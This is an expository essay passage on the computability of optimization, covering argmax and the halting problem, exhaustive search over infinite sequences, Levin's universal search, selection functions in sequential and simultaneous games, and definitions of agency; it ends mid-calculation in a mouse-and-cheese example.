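
For a program P, let f(n) be 1 if P halts at step n and 0 otherwise. Suppose an algorithm A could read the code of any such function and return an option from its argmax. To find out whether P halts, we could give A the code for f and compute f(n) for the number n that A returns. If f(n) = 1, P halts at step n. If f(n) = 0, no number scores higher, so P never halts. A would thus solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The same holds if A may return an option whose value is below the maximum by less than 1, because the shortfall for these functions is always 0 or 1.

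An algorithm that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on will find the halting step if there is one. If there is none, every test returns zero, and the results never justify stopping.

### The maximum value on an interval

The interval from 0 to 1 contains more numbers than there are natural numbers, but it is an easier option space in one respect, because every computable function on it is continuous. In computable analysis, which studies computation with real numbers, a function f on this interval is computable if some program can read ever closer approximations of x and output f(x) to any requested accuracy. The program reads only finitely many approximations before it gives an output, and numbers close enough together can share those approximations, so their values under f must also be close.

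The maximum value of every such function is computable. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) states the result for the minimum values of functions of several variables on a rectangle. A single Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) works for all of these functions. Moody explains the one-variable case in *Limit computable maximum* (2021). The function's highest value at fractions with denominator 2ᵏ approaches its maximum as k grows, because a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval changes little between any two points that are close enough together.

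An algorithm can also determine when its grid is fine enough. It gives the program for f a list of approximations that fits every number in some short interval. If the program returns a value v using only this list, v is within ε/2 of f throughout that interval. Finitely many such intervals cover the range from 0 to 1, so the algorithm can try finer lists until the intervals it has found cover the whole range. The highest v is within ε/2 of the maximum of f, and every point in the corresponding interval has a value within ε of the maximum. The algorithm is therefore an optimizer, with tolerance ε in value, for all computable functions on the interval from 0 to 1. Unlike grid search on the cube, it does not need a slope limit in advance.

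### Why the location is harder to compute

A tolerance by location is harder to meet than a tolerance by value. For example, a function might have a peak of height 1 at 0.2 and another of height 1 + t at 0.8, where t is a tiny number that may be positive, negative or zero. As with the function xy, the best option jumps when t changes sign, so an algorithm that only reads approximations of t cannot always return a point within 0.1 of a best option. If t is 10⁻³¹, choosing the wrong peak lowers the value by only 10⁻³¹ but puts the answer 0.6 away from the best option.

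The algorithm cannot avoid this by reading the code that computes t. Let D be a program that may print "yes", print "no" or run forever. Set t = 2⁻ᵏ if D prints "yes" at step k, t = −2⁻ᵏ if it prints "no" at step k, and t = 0 if it never prints either. Running D for long enough gives t to any accuracy. Suppose an optimizer could read the code of every such two-peaked function and always return a point within 0.1 of a best option. A programmer could then write D to apply this optimizer to the function that D itself defines, and to print "no" if the answer is within 0.1 of 0.8 and "yes" otherwise. An answer near 0.8 makes t negative, so the best option is 0.2. Any other answer makes t positive, so the best option is 0.8. The optimizer is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

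If a function has only one maximum point, an algorithm can compute it to any accuracy. It divides the interval into short pieces, computes the maximum value on each piece more and more accurately, and discards a piece once its maximum is certain to be lower than that of another. Eventually the remaining pieces all lie close to the maximum point. This may take a long time if another peak is almost as high, because the algorithm must compute both heights accurately enough to tell them apart. With heights of 1.00 and 0.99, for example, an accuracy of 0.004 is enough to discard the lower peak.

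### A function with no computable maximum point

In 1955 the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches its maximum at a computable number, meaning one that some program can approximate to any accuracy. Daniel Lacombe and Ernst Specker independently proved, in 1957 and 1959, that some do not (Brattka 2016, *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*). In the two-peak example, each function has a simple best option, and the difficulty is finding it with one method that works for all of them. For Lacombe's and Specker's functions, no program can compute a best option, even a program written for that one function.

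Specker built his example from an infinite binary tree, but a construction with intervals is easier to follow. We number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them side by side. Once program p has approximated a number with an error of less than 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺²⁾, we draw an interval of length 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾ centred on the approximation. Every computable number ends up inside one of these intervals, because some program computes it. But the total length of the intervals is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2, so they cannot cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the numbers they miss are not computable.

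We can now build an objective function by starting with 0 everywhere and subtracting a triangular dip of depth 2⁻ᵏ on the kth interval drawn. The function is computable, since all dips after the kth together lower its value by at most 2⁻ᵏ. It is negative inside every interval and 0 at the numbers outside them all, so its maximum is 0, and it reaches this maximum only at numbers that no program can compute.

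A good score is still easy to obtain. An algorithm can wait for the first ten intervals and return a fraction outside them. The later dips lower that fraction's score by at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001.

A function of this kind must have infinitely many maximum points. If it had only finitely many, a short interval around one of them would contain no others, and the method for unique maximum points would compute that point.

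Brattka also describes how far from computable the problem is. Finding a maximum point of a continuous function f on the interval is exactly as hard as finding an endless path through an infinite binary tree, or finding a zero of a continuous function that has one. Maximizing and zero-finding are equally hard because the maximum points of f are the zeros of f − max f, and the zeros of f, if it has any, are the maximum points of −|f|. Every computable f has at least one maximum point that is "low", meaning that a program that could look up the point's digits would still be unable to solve the halting problem. Brattka calls such solutions "almost computable".

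Similar obstacles arise in engineering. Lee and colleagues proved their result for problems from artificial intelligence, financial mathematics and information theory. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) adds an example from data compression. The rate distortion function gives the lowest data rate at which a compressed signal stays within a permitted level of error. The paper proves that no algorithm solves the general problem of computing the probabilities that achieve this rate.

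### Exhaustive search over infinite sequences

Some infinite sets allow a complete search in finite time, even with black-box access. *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), a blog post by the computer scientist Martín Escardó, presents a short program that searches all infinite sequences of binary digits. Ulrich Berger devised the original version in 1990. The objective is a predicate p, which answers true or false for every sequence. The program returns a sequence for which p is true, if there is one. In Python, with a sequence represented as a function from positions to digits, the method looks like this:

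```python
def prepend(digit, rest):
    return lambda i: digit if i == 0 else rest(i - 1)

def find(p):
    def sequence(i):
        with_zero = lambda rest: p(prepend(0, rest))
        first = 0 if with_zero(find(with_zero)) else 1
        if i == 0:
            return first
        return find(lambda rest: p(prepend(first, rest)))(i - 1)
    return sequence
```

The program first checks whether p accepts any sequence that begins with 0, by applying the same method to the remaining digits and testing the result. If the test succeeds, the first digit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The program then determines the next digit in the same way. It computes each digit only when that digit is needed.

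Suppose p is true for sequences that begin with 1, 0. The program tries a first digit of 0, and p returns false without reading further, so the first digit is 1. With 0 as the second digit, p returns true. Since p ignores all later digits, the program sets each of them to 0, and the answer is 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on.

The search finishes because p is total, meaning that it answers for every sequence. A computation that finishes can read only finitely many digits, and a single limit n applies to all sequences. Suppose there were no such limit. Then for every length, p would need more digits after reading some string of that length. These strings form an infinite binary tree, which must contain an endless path. p would read the sequence along this path forever without answering, which contradicts its being total.

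Each digit the program fixes leaves p fewer digits to read, so the recursion reaches a predicate that reads nothing and returns at once. The program does not need to know n. Escardó (2007) stresses in *Infinite sets that admit fast exhaustive search* that it does not need p's code either.

This works for infinite sequences but not for natural numbers, even though we can represent the number n as a sequence of n zeros followed by a 1. The predicate "P halts at exactly step n" would have to read digits until it finds the first 1. On the sequence of all zeros, it would read forever, so it is not total on the set of all sequences. Escardó notes that a set of natural numbers can be searched exhaustively only if it is finite.

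Exhaustive search also requires p to return an answer for *every* sequence, not only for computable ones. Some infinite binary trees have a simple membership test but no computable infinite path. A predicate that reads digits until they leave such a tree returns an answer for every computable sequence, but the number of digits it reads has no upper limit. Exhaustive search is impossible for the class of predicates that are only required to return an answer for computable sequences.

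The search is finite but can be slow. If p is a Boolean circuit applied to the first n digits, the search may need about 2ⁿ queries, like any black-box method. Many predicates are easier, and the speed also depends heavily on how the search program is written. In the blog post, Escardó uses the search to check whether two functions agree on all sequences. The first version took about a minute on a laptop to distinguish a function that returns the digit at position 10 from one that returns the digit at position 20. A later version, which constructs only the digits that the predicate reads, distinguished positions 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁰⁰ in no measurable time.

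Predicates have only two scores, but the method extends to real-valued objectives. An algorithm can compute scores to within a chosen error and round them to a finite list of levels. It then checks, from the highest level down, whether any sequence reaches that level. *A Constructive, Type-Theoretic Approach to Regression via Global Optimisation* (2020) develops the link between this kind of search and global optimization. *Exact Real Search* (2024) proves the correctness of such algorithms in a formal system and applies them to real numbers. It represents a real number as an infinite sequence of the digits −1, 0 and 1, so an algorithm can search an interval of real numbers much as it searches binary sequences.

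### Levin's universal search

Even when an optimizer exists, people may not know a fast one. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that is as fast, up to a constant factor, as the best program for the task, even if nobody has discovered that program. The method requires a target score and a way to check whether an option reaches it.

Universal search runs all possible programs in parallel and gives each the objective's code as input. In a simple version, program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every fourth, and program i gets a fraction 2⁻ⁱ of all steps. Whenever a program outputs an option, the search uses that program's steps to compute the option's score, and it stops if the score reaches the target. Most programs produce nonsense or run forever, but they cannot block the others.

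If program i takes t steps to find a suitable option and have it checked, the whole search finishes within 2ⁱ · t steps, not counting the time spent switching between programs. The factor 2ⁱ depends on the program but not on the problem. If program 20 solves every circuit with n inputs in n³ steps, universal search solves them in about a million times n³ steps. Levin's method gives a program of ℓ bits about 2⁻ˡ of the total time. A useful program might be 1,000 bits long, which makes the factor about 10³⁰¹, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest.

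The programs also include ones that print a stored answer. For a circuit with n input bits, a program that prints the right input is about n bits long, plus a fixed number of bits for the print instruction. Universal search therefore takes at most as long as trying all inputs, multiplied by a constant and a modest factor that grows with the size of the circuit. If P = NP, it finds an input with score 1 in polynomial time for every circuit that has one, even though no one could identify the program responsible.

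Universal search needs a target because it has no other stopping condition. For circuits, the target is 1, so if a circuit outputs 0 for every input, the search runs forever unless a second process tries all 2ⁿ inputs and then stops it. For the function that returns 1 when P halts at step n, no second process can check every step, because there are infinitely many. Universal search therefore finds the right step if P halts and runs forever if it does not, which is consistent with the halting argument.

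Sometimes an algorithm can work out a suitable target first. For a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1, it can approximate the maximum value and aim for a score just below it. For a concave function, the tangent planes at the tested points give an upper limit on the maximum, and an option within ε of this limit meets the tolerance. For the travelling salesman problem, the user can ask for a round trip shorter than 500 km, and a computer can check any proposed trip by adding up its distances. If the user asks for the *shortest* trip, each candidate must also come with a proof that no shorter trip exists, and the time t in Levin's guarantee includes the time to find and check that proof.

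## Choice rules in games as functions of the objective

In a game, the outcome of a player's move usually depends on what the other players do. The player's objective function therefore depends on the others' choices as well as the rules of the game, and isn't fixed in advance. This makes it natural to describe each player by a selection function, which can take whatever objective arises. Argmax is the standard selection function, but the theory also covers players who choose in other ways.

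### Selection functions and quantifiers

Escardó and Oliva, in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, start with a driver looking for a petrol station. X is the set of stations, R is the set of possible prices, and p: X → R gives the price at each station. The driver chooses using a selection function ε, which takes p and returns a station. (From here on, ε stands for a selection function, no longer a tolerance.) When the prices change, p changes but ε stays the same.

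Escardó and Oliva pair the selection function with a quantifier φ of type (X → R) → R, which takes the same p and returns an outcome instead of an option. For the driver, φ(p) is the lowest price. They call ε a selection function for φ if, for every p,

p(ε(p)) = φ(p).

Here ε(p) is the option the player chooses, p(ε(p)) is the outcome of that option, and φ(p) is the outcome the player wants. If three stations charge 1.80, 1.70 and 1.90 per litre and the player wants the lowest price, ε(p) is the second station and both sides of the equation are 1.70. For a maximizer, ε is argmax with a rule for ties, φ is max, and the equation is the definition of an optimizer with a tolerance of zero.

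The name "quantifier" comes from logic. "There exists" takes a predicate on X and returns true or false, so it has this type when R is the set of truth values. A selection function for it returns an option that makes the predicate true, if there is one, as Escardó's search program does for infinite sequences.

Every selection function ε has a quantifier φ, defined by φ(p) = p(ε(p)), but not every quantifier comes from a selection function. For example, the average of p's values is a quantifier, but if the only two options yield 0 and 1, the average is ½, which neither option yields.

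A quantifier may also return a set of acceptable outcomes, in which case the condition becomes p(ε(p)) ∈ φ(p). This covers approximate optimizers. For example, with a tolerance of 0.02, φ(p) contains every value of p that is at most 0.02 below its supremum.

### Backward induction as a product

In the following game, player 1 picks L or R, and player 2 sees this move and then picks l or r. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's. (As a move, R just means "right".)

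| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| R | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 cannot evaluate L without knowing how player 2 will reply, so backward induction solves the last choice first. If both players maximize their own payoffs, player 2 answers L with r, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and answers R with l, which gives 2 instead of 0. Player 1 would then get 0 from L and 2 from R, so player 1 picks R and the payoffs are (2, 2).

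Escardó and Oliva define a product of selection functions that does this calculation for any two rules. Let q(x, y) be the outcome when player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, and let ε and δ be their selection functions. The function y ↦ q(x, y) gives the outcome of each y while x stays fixed.

y_x = δ(y ↦ q(x, y))

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, y_x))

(ε ⊗ δ)(q) = (a, y_a)

The first line gives player 2's reply to each x, and the second gives player 1's choice in view of these replies. The result is a pair of moves, so the product is itself a selection function whose options are pairs. In Python it takes a few lines:

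```python
def product(first, second):
    def choose(q):
        reply = lambda x: second(lambda y: q(x, y))
        a = first(lambda x: q(x, reply(x)))
        return a, reply(a)
    return choose
```

The objective that player 1 receives depends on player 2's rule. A different rule for player 2 can therefore change player 1's move, even if player 1's own rule and the payoffs stay the same. Suppose player 2 takes the first option that is worth at least 1 to them, tries l first, and falls back on l if neither option qualifies. After L, l is worth 1 and after R it is worth 2, so player 2 always replies l. Player 1 can now get 3 from L and only 2 from R, so the result is (3, 1). A hostile player 2 who minimizes player 1's payoff leads to yet another result:

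| Player 2's rule | Reply to L | Reply to R | Player 1's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own payoff | r | l | R | 2, 2 |
| Take the first option worth at least 1 | l | l | L | 3, 1 |
| Minimize player 1's payoff | r | r | R | 1, 0 |

Player 2 loses one unit here by being easily satisfied. With a threshold of 2 instead of 1, it would make the same replies as a maximizer.

For longer games, the product is nested, so ε₁ ⊗ (ε₂ ⊗ ε₃) covers three rounds. Escardó and Oliva prove that if every round's quantifier has a selection function, the product yields an optimal strategy. A strategy is optimal if, after any earlier moves, even ones that depart from it, following it leads to an outcome that satisfies the current player's quantifier.

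When all players maximize, an optimal strategy is a subgame perfect equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the payoff of (R, r) to player 1 were −1 instead of 1, and player 2 planned to answer every move with r. Player 1 would then choose L, which gives 0, and player 2 would get 2, the most available after L. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on player 2's threat to play r after R, where r gives player 2 a payoff of 0 and l gives 2. Backward induction rules out the threat and still leads to (2, 2). *Compositional game theory* (2016) points out that the equilibrium condition for sequential games is also strictly weaker than optimality for general selection functions.

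The product also solves puzzles that have no opponent. To find values that make a true-or-false formula true, we can treat each variable as a round and give each round a selection function that picks "true" if this leads to success and "false" otherwise. The product then finds suitable values whenever they exist. It backtracks, and it skips variables that aren't needed to evaluate the formula.

With infinitely many such rounds, the product searches infinite binary sequences. More generally, it works for infinitely many rounds if the outcomes are discrete, like whole numbers, and finitely many moves settle the outcome of every play. Escardó and Oliva say that the corresponding infinite product of quantifiers is not well defined.

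### Ties, chance and varying sets of moves

If (L, r) gave player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 2, player 2 would be indifferent after L. Player 1 would get 3 from L if player 2 replied l and 0 if player 2 replied r, so backward induction would lead to (3, 1) or (2, 2), depending on how player 2 breaks the tie. The product can still handle this game, because a selection function that returns a single option already includes a rule for ties.

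Sometimes a modeller would rather let player 2 return both options, or a random one, than fix that rule. Functional programmers handle such results with monads, a standard way of chaining computations that return something more complicated than a single value, such as a set or a probability distribution. If T(X) stands for these more complicated results, a choice rule has type (X → R) → T(X). For the set-valued argmax, T(X) is P(X), the set of all subsets of X.

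Backward induction then also needs a function from T(R) to R, because each of player 1's moves now leads to a set or distribution of outcomes, which player 1 must reduce to a single outcome. In the game with the tie, a cautious player 1 considers only the worst case, and so values L at 0 and picks R. An optimistic player 1 values L at 3 and picks it. If player 2 tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff of L is 1.5, so a player 1 who goes by averages picks R.

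Selection functions also form a monad. In the programming language Haskell, a programmer who has defined this monad doesn't have to write backward induction separately, because Haskell's general function for running a list of computations in order already computes the product of the selection functions.

In the games so far, the moves available in each round did not depend on earlier moves, but in most board games they do. Escardó and Oliva (2022), in *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types*, therefore describe a game as a tree. A tree is either empty, which means the game is over, or has a set of moves and a further tree for each move. In noughts and crosses, the first player starts with nine possible moves, the second then has eight, and a branch ends when somebody wins or the grid is full. Each position has its own quantifier and selection function. If the outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, the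 selection functions alternate between argmin and argmax.

A "dependent type" is a type that varies with a value, as the type of the second move here varies with the first move. Escardó and Oliva wrote their definitions and proofs in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs, so the code they verified can compute optimal strategies for concrete games. In noughts and crosses, swapping min and max at every position makes each player try to avoid three in a row, without changing the game tree or the outcome function. Both versions end in a draw under optimal play.

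### Rules that do not maximize

The players in the product need not maximize. In *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2014) describe a restaurant guest who always orders the second most expensive wine. The guest's selection function takes the prices on the menu and returns a wine with the second highest price. It can be combined with other rules, such as first narrowing the menu to Chardonnay if there is any.

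Another of their examples is one of three judges who decide a contest between A and B by majority vote. This judge doesn't care who wins but wants to have voted for the winner. Let p(x) be the winner if the judge votes x. The judge accepts any vote x for which p(x) = x, called a fixed point of p. If the other two judges both vote for A, only A is a fixed point. If they split, the judge's own vote decides the contest, so A and B are both fixed points. When a function has no fixed point, the rule can accept every option, assuming the judge is equally unhappy with all of them.

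Cleo Nardo's posts on game theory without argmax add rules that relax maximization. *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* (Nardo, 2023) defines a satisficer as a player who may choose any option that scores at least as high as a fixed option s, the "anchor point". Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. A maximizer with slack accepts any option whose score is within a fixed distance of the best. A quantilizer chooses from a top share of the options, such as the best 2%, where a given probability distribution over the options measures the share. In Jessica Taylor's original version, it picks from this share at random.

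Some of these rules are approximate optimizers in the sense of the full definition, and others are not:

| Rule | Options it accepts, given p | Is every accepted option an approximate argmax? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing with slack t | p(x) is within t of the best score | Yes, with value tolerance t |
| Top quantile | x is among the best 2% | Yes, with rank tolerance 2% |
| Satisficing | p(x) is at least p(s) | Only if s is one itself |
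| Fixed point | p(x) = x | No, as outcomes may have no order |
| Constant | s, whatever p is | Only if s is one |

### The constant rule

The constant rule returns the same option s for every p. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma follows such a rule, as does a rock modelled as a player with only one option. The constant rule has the type (X → R) → X and satisfies the equation p(ε(p)) = φ(p), with the quantifier φ(p) = p(s). Therefore, neither the type nor the equation can separate optimizers from things that ignore their input. Nardo accepts this consequence and uses the word "optimiser" for every function of type (X → R) → P(X).

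The narrower definition fixes the quantifier in advance as max, or as max with a tolerance. It then excludes the constant rule, which always returns s, for the same reason it excludes stored answers, unless s is good enough for every objective in the class.

Different choice rules can produce the same moves in a single game. In the worked game, a player 2 who always plays l makes the same moves as one who takes the first option worth at least 1. To tell them apart, we have to change the payoffs. If (L, l) gave player 2 a payoff of 0, the threshold player would answer L with r, and player 1 would switch to R. The constant player would still answer L with l, and player 1 would stay with L.

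Nardo's satisficer is close to this boundary. The anchor s always scores at least as high as itself, so a satisficer can choose s every time. If we know only that a player satisfices relative to s, we can guarantee no higher score than for a player that ignores p and always returns s. Maximizers and quantilizers cannot ignore p if the class contains functions whose best options differ enough.

### Equilibrium when players move simultaneously

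If players move at the same time, nobody can react to anybody else's move, so backward induction has no last choice to start from. Game theorists look instead for combinations of moves that no player would want to leave. This idea works for any choice rule. For a combination x = (x₁, …, xₙ), let Uᵢ(x) be the function that gives the outcome of each option of player i while all other players keep to x. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues call x a selection equilibrium if

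xᵢ ∈ εᵢ(Uᵢ(x)) for every player i,

where εᵢ is player i's set-valued selection function. Each player's move must be one that the player's rule accepts, given the others' moves. If every εᵢ is argmax of the player's own payoff, this is the usual Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the two players in the worked game move simultaneously. If both maximize, there is no equilibrium, because at every combination one player prefers to switch: player 2 to r at (L, l), player 1 to R at (L, r), player 2 to l at (R, r), and player 1 to L at (R, l). But if player 2 takes the first option worth at least 1, (L, l) is an equilibrium, because l is worth 1 to player 2 and L is player 1's best response to l. If both players maximize with a slack of 1, every combination except (R, r) is an equilibrium.

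Two maximizers do have an equilibrium if they can randomize. In this equilibrium, player 1 picks L with probability 2/3 and player 2 picks l with probability 1/2. Both of player 1's moves are then worth 1.5 on average, and both of player 2's are worth 4/3, so neither player can gain by deviating. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, and *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) extends his theorem to games defined by selection functions.

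An alternative definition uses quantifiers and requires the outcome, instead of the move, to be acceptable to every player. The two definitions agree for maximizers but not for the judges. Suppose all three judges want to vote for the winner, and the votes are A, A and B. The third judge has voted for the loser and would rather have voted for A, so this is not a selection equilibrium. But A would still win if the third judge switched to A, so the outcome is acceptable to all three judges and the quantifier condition holds. The condition holds for all eight combinations of votes, while only the two unanimous ones are selection equilibria.

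The selection version gives the more sensible answer here. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges and colleagues prove that every selection equilibrium meets the quantifier condition, and the two notions coincide if the selection functions are closed. A closed selection function that accepts one option also accepts every other option with the same outcome. Argmax is closed, but the judges' rule isn't, because when the other two judges vote for A, A wins whichever way the third judge votes, yet the rule accepts only one of those votes.

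Nardo observes that finding equilibria is itself a choice rule. For two players with option sets X and Y, a game is a function from X × Y to R. The rule takes a game and returns a set of pairs, so its type is (X × Y → R) → P(X × Y). We can therefore treat a group of players as a single player whose options are combinations of the members' options.

A group may lack properties that all its members have. Two maximizers who can each always find a best option may have no equilibrium together, as the simultaneous version of the worked game shows. In the prisoner's dilemma, two maximizers reach an outcome that both consider worse than another available one. Nardo gives another example, in which two children each have a cookie. If only the older child is awake, she steals the younger one's cookie, and if only the younger child is awake, he gets both of them into trouble. If both are awake or both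 are asleep, each keeps one cookie. Being awake together is an equilibrium, but being asleep together is not, because the older child would gain by waking up. Both children care only about outcomes, yet as a group they accept one pair of options and reject another that has the same outcome.

The definition of equilibrium also assumes that the other players' moves stay the same when one player considers a change. Nardo tentatively suggests replacing this assumption for players who are exact copies of each other. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1. If a copy always makes the same move, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so a maximizer cooperates. This changes the objective function but keeps argmax as the choice rule.

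### Can every rule be redescribed as maximization?

A reader of Nardo's series objected that maximizing *some* utility function also produces most of the behaviour the general theory covers, and asked why the extra generality was needed. Whether the objection is right depends on what the utility function may take into account.

Any selection function ε can be described as maximization if the function being maximized may depend on the objective p as well as the choice x. Let v(p, x) be 1 if x = ε(p) and 0 otherwise. A player who maximizes v over x makes exactly the choices of ε. The same construction works for a rule that ignores p and always returns the same choice, so describing a player this way doesn't tell us anything about how the player chooses.

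The claim has more content if the player must maximize v(p(x)) for every p, using a single utility function v over outcomes. Some rules pass this test. The player who takes the first option worth at least 1 maximizes a utility that is 1 for payoffs of at least 1 and 0 otherwise, with ties going to l. The objection is therefore correct for this player, and (3, 1) is also the result of two maximizers playing each other.

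The wine rule fails the test because no function v of the price alone can account for the guest's choices. If three wines cost 10, 20 and 30, the guest orders the one for 20, so v(20) must be greater than v(10). If they cost 10, 20 and 20, the second highest price is 10 and the guest orders that wine, so v(10) must be greater than v(20). A utility function that also depends on the rest of the menu can account for both choices, and Hedges and colleagues concede that an economist could describe the guest this way. They object that this would present the choice as the result of rational optimization, when it may just be a habit.

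The judge who wants to have voted for the winner is an intermediate case. A utility function that depends only on the winner cannot explain why the judge rejects one of two votes with the same result. If the outcome also records the judge's own vote, a utility of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise explains the choice. Nardo notes that we can always count the choice itself as one of its consequences, and so describe any rule as accepting or rejecting options by their outcomes alone. But the rule may still accept different outcomes depending on what else is available, so a single utility function need not exist. For example, the wine rule has none even if the outcome records both the wine and its price, because the same three wines could have either set of prices.

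The objection is therefore strong as a claim about what utility functions can express, especially when the modeller can decide what counts as an outcome. It is weaker against the distinction between optimizers and other choice rules, which concerns the function a rule receives. The restaurant guest receives a list of prices and does not choose the most expensive wine. That remains true even if we can build the guest's habit into another function that the same choice maximizes. Doing so moves the player's preferences from the rule into the function.

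## What an agent takes as input: consequences or goals

An agent's preferences can be part of the function it maximizes or part of the agent itself. To tell these cases apart, we split the objective into a consequence map w: A → O, which gives the outcome of each action, and a utility function u: O → ℝ, which scores each outcome. Here A is the set of actions and O is the set of outcomes, so the score of an action a is u(w(a)).

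An optimizer receives the combined function u(w(a)). An agent with fixed preferences receives only w and returns

g(w) = argmax over a of u(w(a)).

The utility function u is built into g, so changing the agent's goal means changing the agent, whereas changing its circumstances only means giving it a different w.

### Two buttons and two drinks

A drinks machine has a left and a right button, and each button delivers either tea or coffee. This allows four consequence maps, one for each way of wiring the buttons. The tea agent has u(tea) = 1 and u(coffee) = 0, the coffee agent has these utilities swapped, and both press left if the buttons are equally good. A simple device always presses left.

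| Wiring | Left | Right | Tea agent | Coffee agent | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | tea | coffee | left | right | left |
| Swapped | coffee | tea | right | left | left |
| All tea | tea | tea | left | left | left |
| All coffee | coffee | coffee | left | left | left |

Swapping the wires changes the tea agent's choice but not its goal, since it still gets tea. Only replacing its utility function would make it prefer coffee. The device's choices don't depend on the wiring. They match those of an agent that gives both drinks the same utility and so always uses its tie-breaking rule.

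A general optimizer receives a score for each button. With straight wiring and the goal of tea, the scores are (1, 0), and it presses left. If the wiring or the goal changes, but not both, the scores become (0, 1), and it presses right. The input is the same in both cases, so the optimizer's choice cannot depend on which one changed.

The tea agent may well contain an optimizer. This program builds agents from the `argmax` loop defined earlier:

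```python
def make_agent(utility):
    def agent(w):
        return argmax(["left", "right"], lambda a: utility(w(a)))
    return agent

tea_agent = make_agent(lambda drink: 1 if drink == "tea" else 0)
```

`make_agent` accepts any goal, but `tea_agent` accepts only a wiring. The agent also doesn't need `argmax`, because a table with four entries produces the same choices.

A user who controls the tea agent's input can still get coffee by lying about the wiring. If the wiring is straight and the user tells the agent that the wires are swapped, the agent presses right and coffee comes out. In general, to make an agent maximize some function f, the user supplies a false consequence map w′ with u(w′(a)) = f(a) for every action a. Such a map exists whenever every value of f is also a value of u. The user must know u to construct it, and the method fails if the agent inspects the wires itself.

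We therefore cannot tell from the objective class alone whether a system accepts new goals. When the wiring varies, the tea agent's combined functions include every way of scoring the two buttons with 0s and 1s, and the coffee agent's combined functions form the same class. We also need to know what the system's input represents.

### Garrabrant's type of agency

The tea agent has the type (A → O) → A, which is the type of a selection function. In *(A → B) → A*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant calls this the type of agency and identifies it with doing things on purpose. In his notation, A is an action and B is its result or goal.

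Garrabrant mainly reads the arrows as causal. The action causes the result, and this causal relationship in turn causes the action. For example, someone presses the left button because pressing it brings tea. The arrows can also stand for functions, in which case argmax has this type, with the real numbers as B. Garrabrant suggests more tentatively that gradient descent resembles this type too. The slope at a point maps small changes in x to small changes in f(x), and the algorithm uses the slope to choose a small change in x.

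With two players, the causal arrows form a loop. Player 1's move determines what each of player 2's moves would achieve, which determines player 2's move, which determines what each of player 1's moves would achieve. Garrabrant argues that this makes sense only if the agency arrows lose information. Some loss is inevitable because there are |B|^|A| consequence maps, which is always more than the |A| actions when B has at least two elements. The drinks machine, for example, has four maps and only two actions, so at least two maps must lead to the same action. But this loss does not make the loop consistent. In the worked game with simultaneous moves, both maximizers lose information in this way but still have no equilibrium without randomizing.

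One commenter objects that no single rule can have this type for all sets A and B. If both sets are empty, there is exactly one function from A to B, the empty function, but there is no action for the rule to return. Writing a rule therefore requires some information about the sets. Another commenter adds that someone who knows only one available action can write exactly one rule, the constant rule that always returns that action. The always-left device follows this rule.

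Another comment treats the arrows as logical implication. Suppose that "A implies B", together with some background knowledge K, proves A. In classical logic, K then proves A on its own, because "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. On this reading, the fact that the action leads to the goal contributes nothing. The argument fails in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. There, the weakest K that works is (A → B) → A. The objection counts against a reading in classical logic, but not against the causal or functional readings.

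The comments also distinguish an agent's prediction f from the true consequence map t. An agent with choice rule k aims at the outcome f(k(f)) but gets t(k(f)). If somebody secretly swaps the wires, the tea agent still presses left, so it aims at tea and gets coffee.

### A model that causes the action

In 2020, John Wentworth developed the causal reading by placing the prediction inside the system. An agent has a model of how its action leads to a result, and this model causes the action. The action depends on the model of later events, not on the events themselves, so causation is not circular.

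Wentworth's example is an investor who can put in any amount from $0 to $1. If every dollar returns $1.50, an investor who maximizes net gain puts in $1, and so does a device that always invests $1. The two behave identically until somebody changes how the payout depends on the investment. If the payout is fixed at $1.50 whatever the investment, the investor puts in nothing and gains $1.50 instead of $0.50, while the device still puts in $1.

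A reader asked why Wentworth did not distinguish the actual model from the agent's beliefs about it. Wentworth replied that game theory usually assumes ideal agents know the rules of the game, so changing the rules also changes their model. If the model and the world differ, he thinks the abstraction of the system as an agent has failed. By this strict standard, the abstraction fails for the tea agent as soon as somebody secretly swaps the wires, even though the agent chooses as sensibly as before.

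### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of test to define an agent. A system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a profitable price is an agent because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

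Kenton and colleagues contrast this with an earlier proposal by Orseau and others, under which a system is an agent if knowing its objective makes its behaviour much easier to describe. They object that a single choice between two actions already has a very short description, so knowing the objective cannot shorten it. They also argue that the earlier proposal could wrongly count the rock as an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does.

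Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

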